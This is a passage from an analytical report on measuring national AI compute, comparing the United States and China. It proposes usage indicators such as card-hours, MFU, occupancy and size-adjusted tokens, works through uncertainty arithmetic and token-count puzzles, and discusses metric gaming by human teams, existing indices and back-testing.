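If four American labs each matched China's research, the ratio would be 14. Both figures assume that all the chips work equally well and that each task needs the same compute in both countries. If a Chinese model needed half as much compute per task, the advantage would fall from 9 times to 4.5 times. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, but these prices reflect profit margins and discounts as well as compute.

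Idle chips matter much more for the amount of AI work China can run than for the quality of its best model. If China lost a fifth of its usable compute, it could run about a fifth less AI work, but at fivefold annual growth its predicted lag in model quality would increase by less than two months.

For research, the effect should fall somewhere in between. AI Futures Project modeled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the number of top researchers a thousandfold while compute stays the same. It estimated that progress would speed up only 25-fold, because the researchers would be short of chips for experiments. The trends that scaling01 fits to Epoch's index are mixed. OpenAI and Moonshot gained almost the same number of points a year (14.3 and 13.8), while Anthropic gained 25 and the Chinese lab Z.ai 16.2. Moonshot's pace may partly reflect discoveries made elsewhere, so its scores don't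 show how fast its own research would go without a leader to follow.

### Comparisons across many countries

To compare compute across more than two countries, some researchers use the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, but it is a poor measure of AI chips. It ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use, and relies on owners to submit results. Most large commercial AI clusters are missing, and China has largely stopped taking part.

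Even a better list would not show that chip counts forecast well, because two countries have most of the chips and most of the leading models. The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and 50 good models, and China has 10 percent and 30 models. Suppose each of 18 other countries has 1 percent and one model. The correlation between compute and models is then high, at 0.91, but a straight line fitted to these data predicts eight or nine models for China, less than a third of the actual number.

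Wealth can produce such a correlation too. Rich countries have more chips, universities, investors and software companies, and any of these could explain their models. Success in AI also leads to more chips, since a company with a successful model can raise money to buy them. Power capacity has the same weakness as a predictor. Everlyn and colleagues expect Europe, the Middle East and Africa together to have about 14 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2026, more than half of China's 24, but the American lead over that region is generally thought to be longer than a matter of months.

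Forecasts are about change, so a more relevant test is whether the lag in models follows the compute gap over time. AI Futures Project put the American advantage at five to one in 2024, and estimates for late 2026 are mostly six to nine to one. Over part of that period, the lag shrank on at least one measure. The British government's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that two leading open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind on narrow cyber tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This is only a rough test, because the compute estimates come from different methods and new chips take time to produce new models. Still, a forecaster who relied on the compute ratio alone would have expected the lag to grow.

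## Better indicators of usable national compute

To improve on the compute ratio, a forecaster needs regular data on what happens to chips after delivery. The OECD made this point in its 2023 blueprint for planning national AI compute, which counts both availability and use as part of a country's capacity. It found that no country had data on either. The seven indicators below are a proposal for filling that gap. They measure training and inference separately because a chip fleet that is good at one can be poor at the other.

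### Seven proposed indicators

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Possible publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-hours used | Chips running a job × hours, by chip model, with separate totals for training and inference | Operators' scheduling logs | Statistics offices, or China's national computing platform |
| Delivered compute, for training | Training card-hours × rated speed per hour × productive time share × MFU | Training logs | Developers, or a statistics office as a national total |
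| Largest trainable set | Chips in the largest completed run of a single model, in H100e | Run logs and the finished model | Developers, with an outside auditor |
| Size-adjusted tokens, for inference | 2 × active parameters × tokens, added up over all models | Billing records | Cloud and telephone companies |
| Electricity used by AI halls | Metered electricity ÷ what the hall would use at full load | Meters in each hall | Grid operators or energy inspectors |
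| Rental-price ratio | Market rent per hour ÷ hourly cost of owning and running the chip | Contracts and listed prices | Price-reporting companies |
| Standard test runs | Measured speed ÷ rated speed, averaged over randomly chosen clusters | Identical training and inference jobs | A research institute such as CAICT |

Card-hours are the easiest indicator to start with, at least in China. In January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at major computing companies by the end of the year, CCTV News reported. By September the national platform had connected all 31 provinces and collected billions of monitoring records, according to Xinhua. If those records show which chips are running jobs, the ministry could publish a quarterly occupancy rate at little extra cost. It is unclear from the September announcement whether the platform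 collects data from inside the private fleets of ByteDance and Alibaba, which matter most.

A card-hour counts the same whether the chip is doing useful work or repeating a failed job. Delivered compute corrects for that, but it depends on developers calculating MFU in the same way. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that training servers operate 80 percent of the time on average, and that even well-optimized models reach only 35 to 45 percent of the chips' rated performance during that time. Together, these figures imply that such models use 28 to 36 percent of rated capacity overall. It also says that many AI teams don't know their actual utilization and tend to assume it is higher. Utilization data should therefore come from logs, since managers' estimates in a survey would probably be too high.

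A Chinese government target could serve as a test for the largest trainable set. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies to develop 22 computing technologies by 2026, including a software platform that can train stably on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days, with at least 95 percent of that time productive. The target is for new software, and existing clusters are not required to meet it. The National Data Administration reports that 42 clusters with 10,000 or more chips have been built, but the number that have completed such a run would be much more informative.

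The pass mark is too strict to use alone. Reflection trained Beam in 21.9 days with 77 percent productive time, so that run would fail on both measures despite producing a model with 501 billion parameters. Publishing the number of chips, the length of the run and the productive share together would be better. The indicator also lags behind construction, because a new cluster scores nothing until its first run ends. But it would catch problems that a chip count misses, such as the mix of three chip generations that Tom's Hardware describes at Colossus 1.

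Electricity data may soon improve too. China's 2026 energy inspections include computing facilities, and officials aim to inspect all computing facility companies by the end of 2027, according to the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026). Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), is checking sites with more than 800 standard racks against energy limits. Inspectors could record the power use of AI halls separately from that of ordinary servers. Even then, the readings would mainly show which halls are switched off, because idle chips and badly run jobs also use power.

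Rental prices react faster than any of the other indicators. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1.50 an hour in depreciation and required return, plus 50 cents for power and staff. If it rents for $3, the ratio of rent to total cost is 1.5 and chips are scarce. If it rents for $1, the ratio is 0.5. The owner will keep it running because the rent still covers power and staff, but nobody would buy another one to rent out at that price.

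SMM, a Shanghai company best known for metal prices, launched a rental price index for several GPU models at a conference in November 2026, Yicai Global reports. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said there that rentals made up only 5 percent of China's computing supply, though he expected 30 percent within three years. Rental prices therefore reflect only a small part of the market for now. They should also be kept separate for each chip model, because an average could look normal while customers competed for H200s and older domestic chips sat unused.

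The standard tests would supply what none of the others can, a measurement that operators didn't make themselves. A national average doesn't require testing every site. If speeds typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, 25 randomly chosen clusters would give a standard error of 2 points:

10 ÷ √25 = 2

The true average would then usually lie within 4 points of the result. A one-day test on 1,000 chips at each site would take 600,000 card-hours, less than 0.02 percent of the 3.8 billion that CAICT counted for 2025. Operators could refuse the test or tune their machines for it, and a good result would show only what a cluster can do when it has a job to run.

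### A worked comparison

Suppose Country A has twice as many chips as Country B, measured in H100e, but uses them less well.

| | Country A | Country B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.50 |
| Share in service | 70% | 90% | 1.29 |
| Occupancy | 35% | 80% | 2.29 |
| Productive time share | 85% | 95% | 1.12 |
| MFU | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Overall efficiency | 6.2% | 27.4% | 4.38 |
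| Delivered compute, as H100s at full rated speed | 62,475 | 136,800 | 2.19 |

Overall efficiency, the product of the four percentages, is the share of the fleet's rated capacity that becomes useful work. Country B delivers about 2.2 times as much useful work as Country A with half the chips. B's figures are good but realistic, since its occupancy and MFU are close to Uptime Institute's averages for training. A's occupancy is close to CAICT's national figure for China.

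Occupancy accounts for more than half of the difference in efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If A found enough customers to raise its occupancy from 35 to 77 percent, it would catch up with B without buying a chip or improving its software. The comparison is also most sensitive to errors in occupancy. If A's true occupancy were 25 percent, B would deliver 3.1 times as much as A, but if it were 50 percent, B would deliver 1.5 times as much.

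B does more total work but may not have the better model. If A had 100,000 of its chips in one well-run cluster and B had spread its chips over 50 sites, A could run the larger training job. A would then have the larger set of chips that can train one model together, but less delivered compute, and a forecaster could use both measures.

### Where the uncertainty lies

For China, estimates of how many chips are in use are uncertain partly because the share in use is about as poorly known as the total. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total, a factor of 2.7, and 10 to 30 percent for the share in use, a factor of 3. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives 180,000 to 1.44 million H100e in use, a factor of 8.

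That range is too wide if the two errors are independent, because they will often partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the spreads of independent errors add as squares:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 2.67)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.4

The result is a range of roughly 240,000 to 1.1 million H100e at work. The same formula shows what better data would achieve.

| What analysts find out | Remaining uncertainty in chips at work |
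|---|---|
| Nothing new | Factor of 4.4 |
| The exact number of chips | Factor of 3.0 |
| The exact share at work | Factor of 2.7 |

Better data on use would therefore help slightly more than better data on chips. The advantage is probably larger than that, because the uncertainty about use may be wider than a factor of 3. ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 percent is a judgement from conversations, and CAICT's figure of 36.8 percent falls outside it. Data on use should also be easier to collect, since most operators already keep logs for billing and scheduling, while smugglers hide their chips.

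When independent errors combine in this way, the largest ones account for most of the total. If MFU were uncertain by a factor of 2, from 20 to 40 percent, including it would raise the combined factor only from 4.4 to 5.1. A research group with a limited budget should therefore narrow the widest range first and leave small refinements, such as the exact H100e value of a 910C, for later.

The formula fails when the errors are related, as they are in ChinaTalk's second estimate of the chip stock. Nick Corvino got that estimate by dividing China's workload by the share of chips in use, so multiplying it by the same share gives back the workload, and the uncertainty about use cancels out. ChinaTalk also writes that each percentage point of use moves the estimate by about 186,000 H100e, but this is an average over the whole range. An error of a few points matters far more when a small share of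 chips is in use. Near 10 percent, one more point lowers the estimate by about 500,000 H100e, while near 30 percent it lowers it by only 60,000.

### When a raw count is enough

A simple break-even test shows whether differences in use could overturn a lead in chips. The leader still does more work as long as:

leader's chips ÷ follower's chips > follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency

To close an eightfold gap in rated capacity, which is about the size of the American lead, the follower would have to use its chips eight times as efficiently as the leader. If the leader turned 20 percent of its rated capacity into useful work, the follower would need 160 percent, which is impossible. Even if every American chip delivered only 11 percent, the model FLOP utilization (MFU) that The Information reported for xAI, Chinese chips would have to deliver 88 percent, far higher than any published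 training run has achieved.

A raw chip count is enough to tell which of the two countries can do more AI work in total. Country B is 4.4 times as efficient as Country A, and a larger difference between two real countries would be hard to find. If the leader had eight times as many chips as the follower but was only as efficient as A, and the follower was as efficient as B, the leader would still do 1.8 times as much work.

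The answer is less certain if the count includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which cuts the American lead to less than fivefold. In the same extreme case, the two countries would then do about the same amount of work. There is no evidence that American companies are that wasteful or Chinese ones that efficient, but a forecaster could no longer rule out equal output by arithmetic alone.

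An installed chip count gives an upper limit on what a country can do, and a rough guide to its growth if its efficiency stays about the same. It is a poor basis for comparing countries with similar stocks, because a twofold difference in occupancy can reverse their order. Even a lead too large for such differences to reverse may be much smaller or larger than the count implies, which matters when estimating how many months ahead a country is.

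### What token counts measure

Tokens seem to offer a way around these problems, since they measure output directly. China's daily use reached 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). A reader commenting at ChinaTalk noticed that this doesn't fit Corvino's estimate of the chip stock. Corvino assumes that an H100 handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour:

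140 trillion ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 7.3 million H100e

That is 2.6 times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips available to China, and it assumes that every chip runs day and night. With 20 percent of the chips running, China would need about 36 million H100e, well above the 20 million that ChinaTalk gives for the whole world. A low chip count therefore can't explain the gap.

The conversion rate is the most likely problem. Daily use had passed 500 trillion tokens by June, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At Corvino's rate of 222 tokens a second per H100e, that would take 26 million H100e. This rate is reasonable for generating output with a large model but much too low for processing input, or prefill. An H100 at 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed could prefill about 71 million tokens an hour for a model with 20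 billion active parameters, nearly 90 times Corvino's rate.

Most of the tokens are probably input. TechNode notes that agents repeatedly retrieve information, read context and process feedback, so an agent may read thousands of tokens for each one it writes. Operators can also store the results of text the model has already read, which makes rereading it cheaper still. Suppose 90 percent of the tokens are input, at 20 million an hour, and 10 percent are output, at 2 million an hour:

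1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 20 + 0.1 ÷ 2) ≈ 10.5 million tokens an hour

At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would keep about 554,000 H100e busy, or about 20 percent of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. These rates are invented and others would give a very different answer, so the calculation shows only that the official figure is compatible with a fleet of that size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats prefill and decode separately when it estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, and national statistics should also separate them.

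The official token count could also be inflated, or include small models that run on phones and ordinary servers. Corvino's workload estimate may be too low. The 237,000 H100e he estimates for all inference would produce only 4.6 trillion tokens a day at his own rate, about 3 percent of the official count.

Growth in tokens is an equally poor guide to growth in computing. Between March and June 2026, daily tokens rose 3.6-fold, while China's official AI computing capacity rose only 16 percent, from 1,882 EFLOPS (科技四少) to 2,185 EFLOPS (每经网). Tokens per unit of capacity therefore tripled. Busier chips and better software could explain part of that, but a shift toward agents that reread long documents probably explains more.

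Other token figures cover different periods and markets, and it is easy to mix them up.

- China Telecom handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, 15 times as many as at the start of the year, as 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*, reports. That is a monthly total. It comes to about 3.9 trillion a day, less than 1 percent of the national figure for June.
- CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast for the whole year. If daily use simply stayed at 500 trillion from July to December, those six months would account for 92 quadrillion. The first half would then have averaged only 44 trillion a day, less than a third of the official figure for March, so the two sources must count differently.
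- EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives Chinese models 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in a week of November. These figures follow the nationality of the model, and a Chinese open-weight model can run on American chips. They also cover a small part of the market, about a twentieth of China's official daily volume. The Chinese total rose 49 percent in a week and the American one fell 27 percent, which no change in hardware could explain.

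Adjusting for model size removes one of these distortions. If one country serves 100 trillion tokens with a model that has 5 billion active parameters, and another serves 25 trillion with a model that has 40 billion, the second does twice as much arithmetic:

2 × 5 billion × 100 trillion = 10²⁴ operations

2 × 40 billion × 25 trillion = 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This adjustment measures work done rather than usefulness, so a developer that makes a smaller model just as good will score lower for the same service. The formula also leaves out the computation used for attention, so it undercounts work on long documents. A token written during decode usually occupies a chip longer than a token read during prefill, even though the arithmetic is the same. Companies should therefore report new input, stored input and output separately.

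### Gaming and secrecy

Any of these indicators could become less accurate once people's budgets or careers depend on it. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's article, mentions reports that some teams reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. besthub.dev's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* claims more broadly that many AI labs run redundant jobs so that managers won't give their chips to someone else. Both accounts are second-hand and probably draw on the same reporting, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. But a team that can lose its chips for leaving them idle clearly has a reason to keep them busy.

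Such reruns raise card-hours and electricity use, and may even raise MFU, because a pointless training job can run very efficiently. But they don't add a finished model or a paying customer, so publishing the indicators together makes cheating harder. If card-hours doubled while size-adjusted tokens and completed training runs stayed the same, an auditor would know to check for reruns.

Chinese local governments are starting to reward tokens as well as chips. Beijing is drafting ratings for "token factories", data centres that sell model output, based partly on how many models they support and how fast they process tokens. Other places offer small companies token vouchers and loans, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026). An operator could improve its rating by listing dozens of small, fast models that nobody needs. Xinhua says China is also developing national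 rules for metering tokens, but these would help only if they took model size into account. Small models can also inflate tokens per watt, which Zheng Zheng proposes as the main measure of a data centre's energy efficiency.

The design of a subsidy affects how easy it is to abuse. 科技四少 reports that Hunan pays 10 percent of the equipment and software costs of AI computing projects above 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan, which rewards capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Hubei's vouchers cover 10 percent of a customer's actual computing bill. A genuine customer who ran useless jobs would still pay the other 90 percent. But if the customer and the data centre had the same owner, that owner would be paying itself and could keep the voucher as profit, minus the cost of electricity. Auditors should therefore exclude sales between related companies.

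Companies also have good reasons to keep their figures secret. A competitor that knew how many chips a developer used for training could guess when the developer's next model was coming. Statistics offices handle similar worries about factory data by publishing totals and keeping each factory's answers confidential. This is harder for AI because a few companies own so many of the chips. If a national total covered only two large firms, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

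Publishing late would protect companies, but the totals would be out of date. If a country's stock of chips doubles every nine months, a six-month-old total is only 63 percent of the current one. Rates such as occupancy go out of date more slowly and reveal less about any one company's size. A sensible compromise would be to publish rates every quarter and totals once a year. Governments may resist even that, since a low rate would embarrass them and a precise one could help a rival plan its export controls.

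### Existing indices

None of the main published indices would show that Country B does more work than Country A.

| Index or proposal | What it measures | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's computing power index | Recent server shipments × average speed, combined with indicators of industry, technology, environment and applications | A has twice the computing scale |
| OECD's cloud data | The best GPU on offer in each cloud zone | Depends on where cloud companies offer GPUs |
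| Clancy and Naugle | Total computing speed and the number of frontier models | A has twice the computing power |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Compute as background to a score for AI policy | No compute score |

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) adds up six years of AI server shipments, using the average server speed for each year. A server counts in full for six years, even if it is broken or was never installed, and then drops out of the total. The white paper converts AI computing to 32-bit operations, which supports the idea that a change of number format caused the jump in China's official total in 2025. It also gives two totals for 2021, 202 EFLOPS from shipments of all kinds of computing equipment and 140 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure, so a forecaster who used the first in place of the second would overstate infrastructure capacity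 by more than 40 percent.

The OECD worked with Oxford University Innovation to map cloud computing by country. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents the project as a way to fill part of the gap the 2023 blueprint identified. The working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025), counts the cloud regions of large providers and sorts them by what their chips can do. A newer version maps availability zones, the smallest locations customers can choose. According to the OECD's *AI compute*, software queries each provider's public catalogue and places every zone in a tier by the best GPU it offers.

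This method is cheap, repeatable and works the same way for every country, so it is useful for finding places where local companies can't rent a suitable chip at all. But the OECD warns that a GPU's presence in the catalogue doesn't show how many there are. A zone with eight A100s gets the same top rating as one with 50,000 B300s. The data also leave out private clusters, and the OECD has yet to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. It plans to include energy use and data-centre capacity, which would help show scale but not whether the chips were being used.

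Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring national AI power by total zettaFLOPS (thousands of EFLOPS) and the number of frontier models a country has in each generation. They compare it with air power, where a few modern fighters can beat a larger number of old ones. Counting models improves on counting chips alone because it includes something the chips produced. Air force commanders also want to know how many of their aircraft can fly today, which suggests that a measure of AI power should include how much of a country's compute is usable now.

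*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) takes the most cautious approach. It describes each country's supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions but leaves them out of the score, because having more compute doesn't make a country's AI policy better. It also doesn't present the listed facilities as national totals, since public sources rarely give a complete inventory or show how fully companies use the hardware. This suits a study of regulation, but forecasters still need a numerical estimate of usable compute.

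The proposals that come closest to measuring delivered compute are from Chinese industry. Tencent Cloud's formula includes factors for speed and load. Zheng wants data centres to report how much capacity they have installed, how much is allocated and how much is completing productive tasks. Qian Depei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, made a similar plea about supercomputers in November 2026. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026) reports that Qian wants operators to compete on application results as well as machine performance. None of these proposals has produced a national statistic.

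### Testing the indicators against the past

A new indicator is worth collecting only if it gives more accurate predictions than a chip count does. A back-test would check this by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened. Developers are a better unit of analysis than countries, because the United States and China alone would give far too few cases. Following ten developers over six half-year periods would give 60 observations, but these would not be fully independent, because a company's results in one period resemble those in the next.

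The researchers should choose the outcomes before looking at the data. For training, the outcome could be each developer's best score on a broad capability index 12 months later. For inference, it could be revenue or the number of tasks customers completed. Token volume would be a bad outcome because it is already one of the indicators, so it would partly predict itself.

They would then make three sets of forecasts, one from raw chip counts, one from delivered compute or another indicator, and one that assumes each developer keeps its current position relative to the leader. To avoid fitting the formula to the answer, they would leave out one developer, estimate the formula from the other nine, predict the missing one, and repeat this for all ten. They should use only figures that were available at the time of each forecast, because later revisions would make the indicator look better than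 it could have been in practice. The measure of success is the reduction in the average error:

improvement = 1 − (indicator's average error ÷ raw count's average error)

If forecasts based on chip counts were off by five months on average and those based on delivered compute were off by four, the average error would be 20 percent smaller. Forecasts based on delivered compute should also be more accurate than a forecast of no change, which is often hard to beat over a single year.

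Too few developers have published their utilization to run the full test now. If companies began reporting it in 2027, the first useful results might come around 2029. Until then, sudden changes in who uses which chips allow smaller tests. One example is Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1. A forecast based on chip counts would predict no change in American AI output, while one based on delivered compute would predict a rise. Records of the site's work before and after May 2026 would show which forecast was right.

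A back-test could also show that data on use adds little to the raw chip count. This would happen if most developers used their chips about equally well, or if the efficient developers were also those with the most chips. Forecasters could then keep counting chips, which costs much less.
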